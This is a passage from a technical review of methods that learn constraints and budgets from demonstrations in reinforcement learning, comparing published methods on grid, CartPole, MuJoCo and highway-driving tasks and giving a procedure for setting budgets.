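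Gaurav compares the method with Anwar and colleagues' zero-budget neural-network method and with an imitation method. The imitation method trains a network to distinguish the agent's steps from the demonstrator's and adds ln(1 − c) to the known reward, where c is the network's output. All figures are averages over five training runs, and lower is better.

| Task | Constraint error: imitation | Zero budget | Positive budget | Visit distance: imitation | Zero budget | Positive budget |
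|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 0.36 |
| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| CartPole, right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 12.32 | 1.63 |
| CartPole, middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 7.23 | 13.21 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 8.02 | 9.50 | 6.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 14.38 | 7.50 | 10.16 |

The method with a positive budget has the lowest constraint error on every task and the lowest visit distance on every task except HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the zero-budget method has a lower visit distance, even though its constraint error is seven times as high. Gaurav attributes this to the planner, which did not find the best policy for the more accurate constraint. The difference may also be due to chance, because visit distances on this task varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of about 5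 and 7.5.

The comparison favours the method that assumes a positive budget, because Gaurav generated the demonstrations with a planner that had a positive budget and gave the learner the same value. In the two CartPole tasks, the cart may start in a costly region and needs a large budget to leave it. The demonstrations therefore contain costly steps, and a method with a budget of zero can fit them only by assigning those steps zero cost. The largest differences in visit distance are on these two tasks. Ant and HalfCheetah also had positive budgets.

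The grids are closer to a fair test. Gaurav and colleagues set the budget for them at 0.99, so that entering a single cell with a cost of 1 would break the constraint. This works for a policy that always takes the same path, but a policy that randomises could still enter such a cell in 99% of its runs. The positive-budget method has a slightly lower constraint error on grid A (0.08 against 0.11), and its lead on grid B is still large.

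Tuning may explain part of the remaining difference. For the zero-budget method, Gaurav and colleagues mostly reused the original settings, and they say the method may need more careful tuning for each task. The 2023 paper lists budgets of 50 and 30 for the two CartPole tasks, but the thesis lists 20 for both and reports identical results.

The method trains a new policy in each round, but it took about as long overall as the other methods. On Grid A it took 1 hour and 16 minutes, while the zero-budget method took almost 11 hours, but on HalfCheetah it took about two hours longer than the zero-budget method.

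### Constraints from recorded drivers

Gaurav and colleagues also applied the method to recordings of cars on a German highway. The task was to reach the far end of the road without a collision, and the constraint to be learned involved the car's speed and its distance from the car in front. With all three methods, the learned constraint required more distance at higher speeds, with a gap of about 3 to 4.5 seconds.

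At 20 m/s, all three methods gave a minimum distance of roughly 60 to 80 metres, or 3 to 4 seconds of travel. At 40 m/s, the positive-budget method gave 125 to 150 metres, or about 3.1 to 3.8 seconds, while the other two gave 160 to 180 metres. Those two also assigned high costs to some very large gaps, which makes little sense as a safety rule.

Nobody knows the drivers' true constraint, so constraint error can't be calculated for this test. Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence that they found the true constraint, since all three learned from the same recordings. A driver may leave an 80-metre gap because traffic is light, or because they want to be closer but follow a rule. The learner cannot distinguish between the two when the only reward is for reaching the end of the road.

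A second test used recorded lane changes to learn a constraint on sideways speed. The learned costs discourage moving away from the target lane. At 10 metres from the lane, the car has to move towards it at 1 m/s or more, while at 2.5 metres any sideways speed is acceptable. The other two methods found no usable constraint. But a requirement to move towards the target lane is more a description of the task than a limit on how to perform it.

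Gaurav presents this as a constraint that adapts to changing traffic, because the network's inputs include the distances to nearby cars. But Gaurav also explains in the thesis that the experiment used only lane changes with no other vehicles around. The recordings therefore cannot show how drivers adjust to traffic.

### Learning a penalty instead of a budget

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021, 2022) learn a penalty for each feature of the environment and subtract it from the known reward, so their method needs no budget. It adapts maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which models the demonstrator as noisily rational. The 2022 version, *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, uses 92 features to describe each step on a 9-by-9 grid: one for each of the 81 cells, one for each of the 8 actions, and 3 for colours.

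Training changes each penalty in proportion to

$$\text{expected count of the feature}-\text{observed count},$$

where the expected count comes from the model with the current penalties. If the model predicts more visits to blue cells than the demonstrations contain, the penalty for blue rises.

For the delivery robot, the relevant feature is the number of steps in the zone. The demonstrator averages one such step per run. With no penalty, the model crosses the zone in 98.2% of its runs and averages 3.93 steps there, so the penalty rises until the model's average matches the demonstrator's. This happens when the model crosses in 25% of its runs, at the penalty of about 1.27 per step calculated earlier.

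To compare the method with ones that learn forbidden sets, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty w into a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the feature is forbidden:

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w-\sigma)/\sigma}}.$$

Here σ is a pooled standard deviation of the rewards with and without the learned penalties. Penalties near zero are supposed to have a low probability, but the formula gives a penalty of exactly zero a value of 27%. The result depends on how a penalty compares with the spread of rewards, not on the amount of evidence, so it is better to read it as a score than as a Bayesian posterior probability.

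When the method treated every feature with a score of at least 0.6 as forbidden, it did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's method on a single grid with absolute prohibitions. Glazier and colleagues report in the 2021 version that it did better than Scobee and Sastry's when there were few demonstrations. They also tested it on random grids with six forbidden cells and a 10% chance that an action fails, where false alarms became rarer as the number of demonstrations grew. The 2021 version also reports few missed constraints, but the 2022 version drops this measure because demonstrations contain little information about cells that no sensible path goes near.

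Another experiment moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the forbidden cells, and gave the learner 50 demonstrations on the new grid. The learner learned faster and reached a higher final reward when it started from the penalties learned on the old grid. However, it had then seen 100 demonstrations in total, compared with only 50 for the learner that started without those penalties. The experiment shows that old penalties are a useful starting point, but doesn't test how they work on a new grid without further demonstrations.

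Every true penalty in these experiments was the size described earlier, large enough to justify a twelve-step detour to avoid one violation. On a 9-by-9 grid, this is nearly as strict as a ban. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can distinguish a minor violation from a serious one, which is the main reason to use penalties.

The 2021 version adds a psychological model of choice. The agent's attention switches at random between the task and the constraints, and its preferences build up until it acts. This model can reproduce a human tendency to favour compromises. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 when only the task matters, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when the constraints matter too. Averaging the two sets never makes the middle action the most likely, but the attention model can. In tests on 100 random grids, agents using the attention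 model reached the goal in fewer steps and with fewer violations than those using averaging. But the demonstrations came from an optimal planner, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people for later, so their claim that the trade-offs are human-like remains untested.

### Can ordinary inverse reinforcement learning do the same?

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can replace specialised constraint-learning methods. This is plausible because, as described earlier, a policy that is optimal under an expected budget is also optimal for the reward r − λc with the right λ. A method with a budget typically has to search for the cost function, the policy and λ. Searching directly for the product f = λc removes the separate search for λ. When r is known, learning f is inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward given, which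 is how Glazier and colleagues' method works.

The learner must be able to adjust the size of f. In the robot example, the penalty is about 1.27 per step in the zone, which a network with outputs limited to between 0 and 1 could not represent.

The closest available test of whether a simple penalty can reproduce constrained behaviour is the imitation method in Gaurav's experiments, which adds a learned penalty of −ln(1 − c) to the known reward. It had a lower constraint error than the zero-budget method on four of the six tasks, and a lower visit distance on four. On grid B and the first CartPole task, it matched the demonstrator's visits almost as well as the positive-budget method did. These results support the view that such a penalty can reproduce constrained behaviour.

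The imitation method learned poor cost functions, however. When the true costs are 0 or 1, a constant cost of 0.5 has an error of exactly 0.25, and the method did no better than this on three of the six tasks. This is probably partly because, as the agent comes to behave like the demonstrator, the network can no longer distinguish the two, and its output drifts towards 0.5 in the places they both visit. Other forms of inverse reinforcement learning don't have this problem, so the result counts against this method more than against the general argument.

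The more basic difficulty is that f contains no budget. When the reward for the short route rises to 14, as in the earlier example, a robot with the learned penalty crosses the zone far more often, while a demonstrator with a budget behaves as before. The user can fix this by setting the budget to the average learned penalty per demonstration. The demonstrator spends an average of one step per run in the zone, so the budget is 1.27. With f as the cost function and this budget, the robot again crosses in 25% of its runs at the higher reward.

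Inverse reinforcement learning can fit the costs, but the user still has to decide whether to treat them as a penalty or add a budget.

### Learning to behave safely without learning a constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, a method that learns neither a cost function nor a budget. It trains a network to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state belongs to the demonstrated ones, and then replaces the reward with

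$$\varphi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\varphi(s))\ln\varphi(s).$$

In a familiar state, this is close to the ordinary reward. If φ is 0.1, the agent receives only a tenth of the reward, minus a penalty of about 2.1. SafeQIL also caps the future reward the agent can expect from an action in an unfamiliar state at roughly the value of the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that enters unfamiliar states can still regain its reward by returning to familiar ones.

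Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, in which a point robot or a car had to reach goals, circle an area, press buttons or push a box. They compared SafeQIL with an unconstrained planner, an imitation method that ignores the task reward, and VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over constraints. Each table entry gives the average reward, followed by the average cost.

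| Task | Unconstrained | SafeQIL | VICRL | Imitation | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's costs were 30% to 92% lower than the unconstrained planner's, but still 29 to 70 per run, while the people had none. VICRL's costs were lower than SafeQIL's on three of the four tasks, though only negligibly on the push task. Its reward collapsed on the button and push tasks, but on the circle task it earned about the same reward as SafeQIL with less than a fifth of the cost.

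Papadopoulos and Vouros also tested versions of SafeQIL on the goal task with parts removed. Without the ceiling on future reward, the average cost fell from 34 to 29. When the ceiling no longer depended on the most similar demonstrated state, the cost was 30. However, the full method had the highest reward, and its costs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3 compared with 14 and 19. These figures come from only three training runs per version.

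The push task shows a general problem for constraint learning. The people earned a reward of 7.5 with no cost, while the unconstrained planner earned only 1.5. Inferring a constraint from behaviour relies on the demonstrator having given up reward, and comparing people with a planner that earns less than they do cannot show what they gave up. Gaurav and colleagues' proof also requires every earlier policy to earn more than the demonstrator.

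SafeQIL avoids this problem by relying on familiarity, but it therefore treats anything the demonstrators had no reason to do as suspect. It also doesn't produce a separate constraint that the user can inspect or combine with a different reward.

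## Setting or inferring the budget

Unlike SafeQIL, the method of Gaurav and colleagues requires the user to specify a budget. Demonstrations alone can't determine the budget, because many combinations of costs and budget permit exactly the same policies.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Multiplying every cost and the budget by the same positive number, as mentioned earlier, leaves the permitted policies unchanged. Adding a constant k to every cost also has no effect if the budget rises to match. In a task that never ends, the constant adds

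$$k+\gamma k+\gamma^2k+\dots=\frac{k}{1-\gamma}$$

to the total cost of every run. With γ = 0.99 and k = 0.01, this is exactly 1. Suppose a cell is off limits, with a cost of 1 and a budget of zero. After the change, ordinary steps cost 0.01, the forbidden cell costs 1.01 and the budget is 1. Someone who reads these numbers might conclude that about one visit per run is acceptable. But ordinary steps already use up the whole budget, so the cell is as forbidden as before.

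A positive budget therefore indicates tolerance only if the cheapest possible behaviour costs nothing. The definition from Liu and colleagues, which compares the budget with the lowest possible cost, avoids this mistake. The same comparison gives a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of numbers. Let C_min be the lowest average cost that any policy can achieve. Then

$$u_\pi=\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[C]-C_{\min}}{\beta-C_{\min}}$$

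is the share of the real allowance that policy π uses, and the policy is within budget when this share is at most 1. Rescaling and constant offsets both cancel out. If β equals C_min, there is no allowance at all. On the slippery floor, for example, even a robot that always takes the detour has an average cost of 0.01, so a budget of 0.01 leaves no room for deliberate crossings.

Learned cost functions usually contain an offset, because a network with outputs between 0 and 1 never reaches exactly zero. An offset of 0.05 per step, which looks negligible on a map, adds up to 5 over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. This total equals the entire budget Gaurav uses for the lane-change task.

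The offset rule fails when runs can end early. In CartPole, adding 0.1 to every cost raises the total discounted cost by 8.7 if the pole stays up for all 200 steps, but by only 4.0 if it falls after 50. No single change to the budget can compensate for both, and the added constant penalizes keeping the pole up.

Gaurav also describes a more general change, similar to a technique called reward shaping:

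$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),\qquad \beta'=\beta-\mathbb E[\Phi(s_0)].$$

Here Φ assigns a number to each state, s′ is the next state and s₀ is the starting state. The formula adds each state's number on arrival and subtracts it on departure, so over an infinite discounted run everything cancels except the starting state's number. Setting Φ to −k/(1 − γ) for every state gives the constant offset.

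Other choices of Φ move costs to a different point in the run. For the delivery robot, without discounting, Φ could be the number of zone steps left on the short route while the robot is inside the zone, and zero elsewhere. The step into the zone then costs 4, and the steps inside cost nothing. The budget stays at 1 because Φ is zero at the start and at the goal. A cost for each step in the zone and a single cost on entry therefore produce the same behaviour.

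The last ambiguity comes from budgets that don't bind. If the robot crosses the zone in every run, its average cost is 4, and it would behave the same with a budget of 4, 10 or 1,000. A demonstrator's average cost is then only a lower bound on the budget.

### Does fixing the budget lose anything?

Gaurav and colleagues argue that the user can fix β at any convenient value without losing anything, because rescaling the costs makes up for it. They add the condition that the learned costs can take arbitrary values. For positive budgets, the argument is correct under that condition. Dividing the constraint by β gives

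$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{c(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\Big]\le 1,$$

so only the ratio of cost to budget matters. For the delivery robot, one crossing uses four times the average allowance for a run, whichever numbers express this.

Their networks don't meet the condition, because they only output values between 0 and 1. Suppose the true rule assigns a cost of 1 to each step in the zone, with a budget of 1, and the user fixes the budget at 2. Rescaling would require a cost of 2 per step, which is above the network's maximum. Even if the network assigns the maximum cost to every step in the zone, a crossing costs only 4, so a budget of 2 lets the robot cross in half its runs, twice as often as the demonstrator.

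The learner can still match the demonstrator if the short route has at least four more steps that the detour doesn't share. Assigning a cost of 1 to four of those steps raises the route's cost to 8, and the robot again crosses in 25% of its runs. The robot now behaves correctly, but the map marks harmless cells as costly.

Fixing the budget too low causes no such problem. With a budget of 0.5, the learner needs a cost of only 0.5 per zone step. In general, if c_max is the highest true cost of a step, a network capped at 1 can represent the rescaled costs only when

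$$\beta_{\text{fixed}}\le\frac{\beta_{\text{true}}}{c_{\max}}.$$

An experiment in both the 2022 paper and the thesis is consistent with this. When Gaurav raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and then to 5.99 on the two 7-by-7 grids, the learned maps marked more cells as costly and moved further from the true costs. The thesis predicts this result on the grounds that a looser budget lets the agent visit more costly cells.

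The costly region has to grow with the budget because each cell's cost is capped. Costs are not discounted on these grids, so one cell with a cost close to 1 is enough to push a run over a budget of 0.99. A budget of 2.99 requires three such cells, and a budget of 5.99 requires six. The agent can move diagonally, so it can reach any cell from any other in at most six moves. At the highest budget, the learner must therefore mark almost every cell on a direct run as costly to push the run over the limit, and a run with only five steps can never exceed the budget. Without the cap, the same demonstrations could have produced three maps that differed only by a scale factor.

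Rescaling also can't turn a budget of zero into a positive one. If the true rule is a ban and the user fixes a positive β, the learner can only give the forbidden cell a very high cost. If that cost is M, the robot can still enter the cell in a fraction β/M of its runs. With a budget of 0.99, the cost must be 990 to limit entries to one run in a thousand. An offset could express the ban exactly, but only if all runs have the same length. The convergence proof for Gaurav and colleagues' method also requires a positive budget, because it uses a cost function proportional to β, which would be zero everywhere if β were zero.

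In the experiments, the budgets came from reasoning about the task, as on the grids, or from trial and error. Gaurav and colleagues tried 30 and 50 for CartPole, and 5 and 15 for the simulated robots and the lane changes. Choosing between such values requires a way to score the results. In a simulator, the user can compare the learned costs with the true ones. For recorded drivers, nobody knows the true costs, and a comparison with the drivers' behaviour can't distinguish between budgets that permit the same policies.

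### Budgets need units

A budget of 20 means little without the highest cost per step, the length of a run and the discount factor. If a step can cost at most 1 and a run has T steps, the largest possible total is

$$\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma},$$

or simply T without discounting. For CartPole, with 200 steps and γ = 0.99, this is about 86.6, so a budget of 20 is 23% of the maximum. The table does the same calculation for Gaurav's other tasks. The thesis gives some budgets twice, with different values in the main text and the appendix.

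| Task | Steps in the longest run | Largest possible total | Budget in main text | Budget in appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 50 | 50 | 0.99 (2%) | 0.99 (2%) |
| CartPole, right | 200 | 86.6 | 20 (23%) | 50 (58%) |
| CartPole, middle | 200 | 86.6 | 20 (23%) | 30 (35%) |
| Ant | 500 | 99.3 | 15 (15%) | 5 (5%) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 100 | 15 (15%) | 15 (15%) |
| Car following | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 (0.1%) | 0.1 (0.1%) |
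| Lane changes | 1,000 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 5 (5%) |

At the start of a CartPole run, a budget of 20 allows about 22 steps at full cost, and a budget of 50 allows about 69. This difference matters to anyone who wants to reuse the learned costs, because a cost function fitted with one of these budgets is not valid with the other.

Discounting also makes what a budget allows depend on when the costs occur. A budget of 20 units covers 22 steps at the start of a CartPole run but about 91 at the end. Few people who say "no more than 20 steps" mean this. If the rule limits a plain count, an undiscounted cost expresses it better, even when the planner discounts reward.

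### When the costs are known

Sometimes a sensor already measures the cost, and only the limit is missing. A vehicle may record its fuel use, for example, without anyone having written down how much a trip may use. The simplest solution is to take the demonstrator's average cost as the budget. If the demonstrator complied with the true budget, any policy that costs no more must comply too:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[C]\le\mathbb E_E[C]\le\beta.$$

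No higher budget has this guarantee unless something else is known about the rule. But if the demonstrator had budget to spare, the system may give up reward unnecessarily.

When the reward is also known, the user can often tell whether the demonstrator left any of the budget unused. An optimal demonstrator that earns less reward than the best unconstrained policy must use the whole budget, so its average cost equals β. If any budget were left, the demonstrator could follow the unconstrained policy in a small share of runs, earn more reward and still comply.

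The reward provides a second estimate of the budget. With a budget of β, up to 4, the delivery robot can earn an average reward of at most 6 + β. A demonstrator who earns 7 must have a budget of 1, which agrees with an average cost of 1. If the demonstrator had an average cost of 1 but an average reward of only 6.5, the reward would imply a budget of 0.5. The disagreement would mean that the demonstrator plans imperfectly or that the assumed reward is wrong.

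A demonstrator that always takes the same route may leave some of its budget unused. For example, a robot that has a budget of 1 and can't mix the two routes takes the detour and uses none of it. An observer can then infer only that the budget is at least what the demonstrator used and less than the cost of the cheapest alternative with a higher reward. Here, that range runs from 0 to just under 4.

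Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, use the demonstrator's average as the limit in a harder setting, where the reward is unknown too. Their starting point is GAIL, the imitation method that Gaurav adapted for comparison. In its original form, the agent's only reward comes from steps that a network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. They add a penalty λ on cost and adjust it by the Lagrangian method after each batch of runs:

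$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,(J_{\text{agent}}-J_{\text{demonstrator}}),$$

where each J is an average total cost and α is a step size.

They call this version CCIL and compare it with two variants. MALM sets aside 30% of each batch to tune λ. CVAG has no λ. It reduces cost while the agent's cost is above the demonstrator's average and otherwise improves the imitation reward.

Shao and colleagues tested the three versions on twelve simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each. They also tested LGAIL, an earlier method that needs a fixed limit, which they set at 90% of the lowest demonstration cost. The table shows the demonstrator's average cost on five of the tasks. The other entries show how much the agent's average cost exceeded it.

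| Task | Demonstrator's cost | GAIL | LGAIL | CCIL | MALM | CVAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 51.1 | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, press buttons | 196.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 392.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 653.2 | 242.3 | 0 | 10.6 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Walker2d | 130.1 | 10.2 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |

GAIL, which ignores cost, exceeded the demonstrator's average cost on all twelve tasks. CCIL did so on seven, MALM on six and CVAG on five, mostly by small amounts. LGAIL exceeded it on eight despite its lower limit, so how well a method enforced its limit mattered more here than the exact limit. Staying within the average sometimes reduced reward. On the car task, CVAG earned 42% of the demonstrator's reward, compared with 61% for GAIL.

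Ten demonstrations give only a rough estimate of the average. On the Ant task, the demonstrations' costs have a spread of about 79. If that is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the demonstrator's long-run average runs from about 597 to 710. CCIL's excess of 10.6 is much smaller than this uncertainty. The same is true of MALM's excess on the car task, where the interval extends about 18 to either side.

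The experiments also can't show whether the inferred budget is right, because Shao and colleagues measure violations against the same average they used as the limit. A fairer test would generate demonstrations under a hidden limit and compare the estimate with it, including on tasks where the limit doesn't bind.

Their motivating example is an electric vehicle whose battery level and temperature are measured but whose safe ranges are unknown. In their added cost functions, however, the threshold is given. For instance, a step in Walker2d costs 1 when a measure of speed exceeds 1, and the method infers only how many such steps are acceptable on average. Finding a safe temperature range would require inferring the threshold for a single step. The upper end of that range is at least the highest temperature in the demonstrations, but the average number of overheated steps can't be calculated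 until the threshold is known.

### When the costs are unknown too

When the costs and the budget are both unknown, learning a cost function and then taking the demonstrator's average cost as the budget is circular, because the learned costs already depend on an assumed budget. In the robot example, the method of Gaurav and colleagues gave the demonstrator an average cost of exactly 1 because the user had set the budget to 1. If the user had set it to 0.3, the demonstrator's average cost would have appeared to be 0.3.

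To give the budget a meaning, the user has to fix two points on the cost scale: something that should cost nothing, such as driving on an ordinary floor, and a reference event with a cost of 1, such as one step in the restricted zone. Suppose the learner used a budget of 0.5 and found a cost of 0.5 per zone step and zero elsewhere. Multiplying the costs and the budget by 2 gives each zone step a cost of 1 and makes the budget one zone step per run on average, which people can discuss without knowing anything about the network.

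Several tasks under the same budget can also show how costs compare. Suppose a second task offers the robot a shortcut over a wet patch, and the robot takes it in half its runs, although doing so always earns more. If y is the cost of crossing the patch, then 0.5y = β, so y = 2β. Crossing the restricted zone costs 4β, so its inferred cost is twice as high. This comparison requires that the same budget applied to each run of both tasks. If the operator allowed more wet-floor crossings because the second task was urgent, the ratio would be wrong.

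### When the reward is unknown as well

If the reward is also unknown, a learner may not even be able to tell that there is a constraint, as the delivery truck showed. Suppose a noisily rational robot crosses the zone in 25% of its runs. Let Δr be the extra reward for the short route, and let λ be the penalty per zone step. The behaviour fixes only one combination of the two:

$$\Delta r-4\lambda=\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}\approx-1.1.$$

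The earlier values, Δr = 4 and λ ≈ 1.27, satisfy this equation. So do Δr = 0 with λ ≈ 0.27, and Δr = −1.1 with no penalty. In the last case, the short route just has a lower reward.

Demonstrations from before the rule existed would determine both Δr and the penalty. If the robot crossed in 98.2% of its runs before the rule, Δr must have been 4, and the drop to 25% afterward gives the penalty. Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment followed this pattern. Without such a comparison, the learner can't predict how the robot would behave if its budget or reward changed, because each solution of the equation implies different behavior.

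It may still be possible to identify behaviour that is certainly allowed. Lindner and colleagues propose such a method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023). As *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes it, the method takes the *feature expectations* of the demonstrations, which are the average totals of measured quantities such as steps in a zone or energy used. The safe set is the *convex hull* of these points, which is the points and all their weighted averages.

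Simple algebra shows why this works without a budget. Write μᵢ for the feature expectations of demonstrator i, and suppose the cost of a step is a weighted sum of its features, with unknown weights w. Demonstrator i then has an average cost of w·μᵢ. If every demonstrator complies and the shares aᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1,

$$w\cdot\sum_i a_i\mu_i=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot\mu_i)\le\sum_i a_i\,\beta=\beta.$$

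Every point in the hull therefore satisfies every constraint of this form that all the demonstrators satisfy, whatever its weights and budget. Rescaling the costs doesn't change this. The result also doesn't depend on the demonstrators' rewards, so the demonstrators can have different goals and needn't be optimal.

Suppose one courier robot averages 2 zone steps and 2 units of energy per run, and another averages no zone steps and 6 units of energy. A policy that averages 1 zone step and 4 units lies halfway between them, so it must be within budget. A policy that averages 1 zone step and 5 units lies outside the hull, and the rule might forbid it. For example, if each zone step costs 2, each unit of energy costs 1 and the budget is 6, both couriers have an average cost of exactly 6, but this policy has an average cost of 7.

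The hull can also be too restrictive. A policy with 1 zone step and 3 units of energy lies outside it, although it uses less energy than the halfway policy and enters the zone no more often. The hull excludes this policy because the data don't show that using less energy is harmless. If the user knows that no weight is negative, the safe set can also include every policy whose feature values are all no higher than those of some single point in the hull.

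Without further assumptions, the hull can't safely be any larger. For any point outside it, some choice of weights and budget allows all the demonstrations but rules out that point. This becomes a serious limitation with many features, because a hull has no volume unless it has at least one more point than there are features. With 20 independent features, that means at least 21 demonstrators or tasks with different averages. The guarantee also covers only average cost, so a policy inside the hull may still have single runs that cost far more than any demonstration.

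*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* instead describes the safe set with a decision tree, which checks one feature at a time against a threshold. The method needs neither the demonstrator's goal nor a simulator. The paper argues that people can read the resulting constraints more easily, and suggests that the tree is less likely to overfit because it uses only the most informative features. But a readable threshold can still be wrong. If no demonstrator drove above 25 m/s, the tree may place its limit near 25 even if the actual limit was 40 and the drivers had no reason to go faster.

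### A procedure for setting the budget

The steps below start with the cheapest source of information and turn to people once the data have narrowed the range.

1. **Look for a limit that already exists.** Among the uses of expected budgets that Gaurav lists are resource limits in inventory planning, capacity limits in network routing and bitrate limits in video streaming. Such limits often come from equipment or a contract, so nobody has to infer them. Another of the listed uses, limiting the time a car spends very close to obstacles, has no such natural number.

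2. **Write down the units.** State what costs nothing, what costs 1, how long a run is, and whether the total is discounted. "One zone step per delivery, on average" is complete if a delivery is one run.

3. **Check whether the limit binds.** If the best unconstrained policy earns about the same as the demonstrator, treat the demonstrator's spending only as a lower bound, and look for a task in which breaking the rule would pay more.

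4. **Calculate a range.** Five crossings in twenty runs give the delivery robot an average of 1 zone step per run. But the 95% interval for its crossing rate, 9% to 49%, corresponds to a budget between about 0.4 and 2. If violations are serious, use the lower end until there are more runs. For a per-run budget, use the most expensive demonstration as the lower bound instead of the average. With ten comparable demonstrations, the next one still has about a 9% chance of costing more than all of them.

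5. **Ask the people responsible for the rule.** Describe outcomes instead of asking for a value of β. To learn which kind of limit they mean, offer two cases with the same average: every delivery spends one step in the zone, or one delivery in four spends four steps there and the others none. Someone who accepts only the first case probably wants a limit on each run. Someone who finds both acceptable may be content with an average.

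6. **Narrow the range with further questions.** If the budget lies between 0.4 and 2, ask whether an average of 1.2 steps would be acceptable, and then try the middle of the remaining range. Three answers reduce its width from 1.6 to 0.2. If people name a limit below what the demonstrator spent, show them the recordings. They may revise the number, but if they don't, some of the demonstrations break the rule, and a method that assumes compliance will learn the wrong costs.

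7. **Repeat the fit with half and twice the budget.** If the learned costs merely halve or double, the budget is only setting the scale. If the costly region changes shape, the network's cap or the cost function's offset may be affecting the result. In that case, lower the budget or remove the cap before relying on the map. This test can't reveal which budget is correct, because a whole family of rescaled constraints would pass it.

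## Learning a constraint that may fail with a stated probability

Some rules, such as "at least 70% of runs must stay within the limit", are easier to state as a failure rate than as an average. Gaurav's thesis presents two ways to learn such a rule, called a chance constraint, from demonstrations. One fits an expected-cost constraint with a smaller budget, and the other fits the chance constraint directly. In both, the user supplies the limit β and the required share of complying runs, δ. In 2025 Gaurav listed this work as awaiting submission to a conference, so it had not yet been peer reviewed beyond the thesis examination.

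### Fitting a tightened budget

The simpler approach reuses the expected-cost method of Gaurav and colleagues but replaces the budget β with β(1 − δ). By Markov's inequality, any policy that meets the smaller budget also meets the chance constraint. On one of the thesis's grids, β is 0.99 and δ is 0.6, so the tightened budget is 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396.

When the costs are known, this conversion can waste much of the allowance, as the earlier example showed. When the learner chooses the costs, the loss can disappear. Suppose 75% of the delivery robot's runs must cost no more than 1, so the tightened budget is 0.25. The demonstrator crosses in 25% of its runs, and its average cost must stay within 0.25, so the learner gives a crossing a cost of 1 instead of 4. The robot can then cross in 25% of its runs, like the demonstrator. Raising δ from 0.75 to 0.9 would change only the scale of the costs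 in this example. The budget would be 0.1 and the learned cost of a crossing would be 0.4, so the robot would still cross in 25% of its runs.

The learned costs are therefore valid only with the tightened budget. With the original chance constraint, a crossing would cost 1, which is within the limit, so the robot could cross every time.

The grid with a budget of 0.396 is an example of how small budgets can make learning harder. Some of its starting cells lie inside the costly region, so some runs exceed the limit whatever the agent does. Tightening the budget failed to recover the constraint on this grid, while the direct method succeeded. The offset in the network's outputs may partly explain this, since an average output of 0.008 per step uses up the whole budget over the grid's maximum of 50 steps.

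### Fitting the chance constraint directly

The direct method alternates between policies and costs in the same way as the expected-cost method, but uses the probability of exceeding the limit instead of the average cost. The planner finds the policy with the most reward among those that stay within β in at least a share δ of runs. The learner then solves

$$\max_c\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb P_\pi(C>\beta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb P_E(C\le\beta)\ge\delta,$$

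where Π is again the list of past policies and E is the demonstrator.

The difficulty is that a run either complies or doesn't. A small change in the costs usually leaves every run on the same side of the limit, so the gradient is zero and the network has nothing to learn from. Gaurav replaces the yes-or-no test with a smooth function:

$$h(C,\beta)=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{C-\beta}{\sqrt{(C-\beta)^2+\varepsilon}}.$$

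The score is close to 1 for runs well below the limit, close to 0 for runs well above it, and exactly one half at the limit. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, a run that costs 0.8 scores 0.95, one that costs 1.2 scores 0.05, and one that costs 4 scores 0.0003. The average score over many runs estimates the share that comply.

Gaurav prefers this function to the more common logistic curve because its slope falls off more slowly away from the limit. The slope with respect to cost is

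$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{2\big((C-\beta)^2+\varepsilon\big)^{3/2}},$$

so except very close to the limit, a run twice as far from it has about an eighth of the influence. The network learns mostly from borderline runs.

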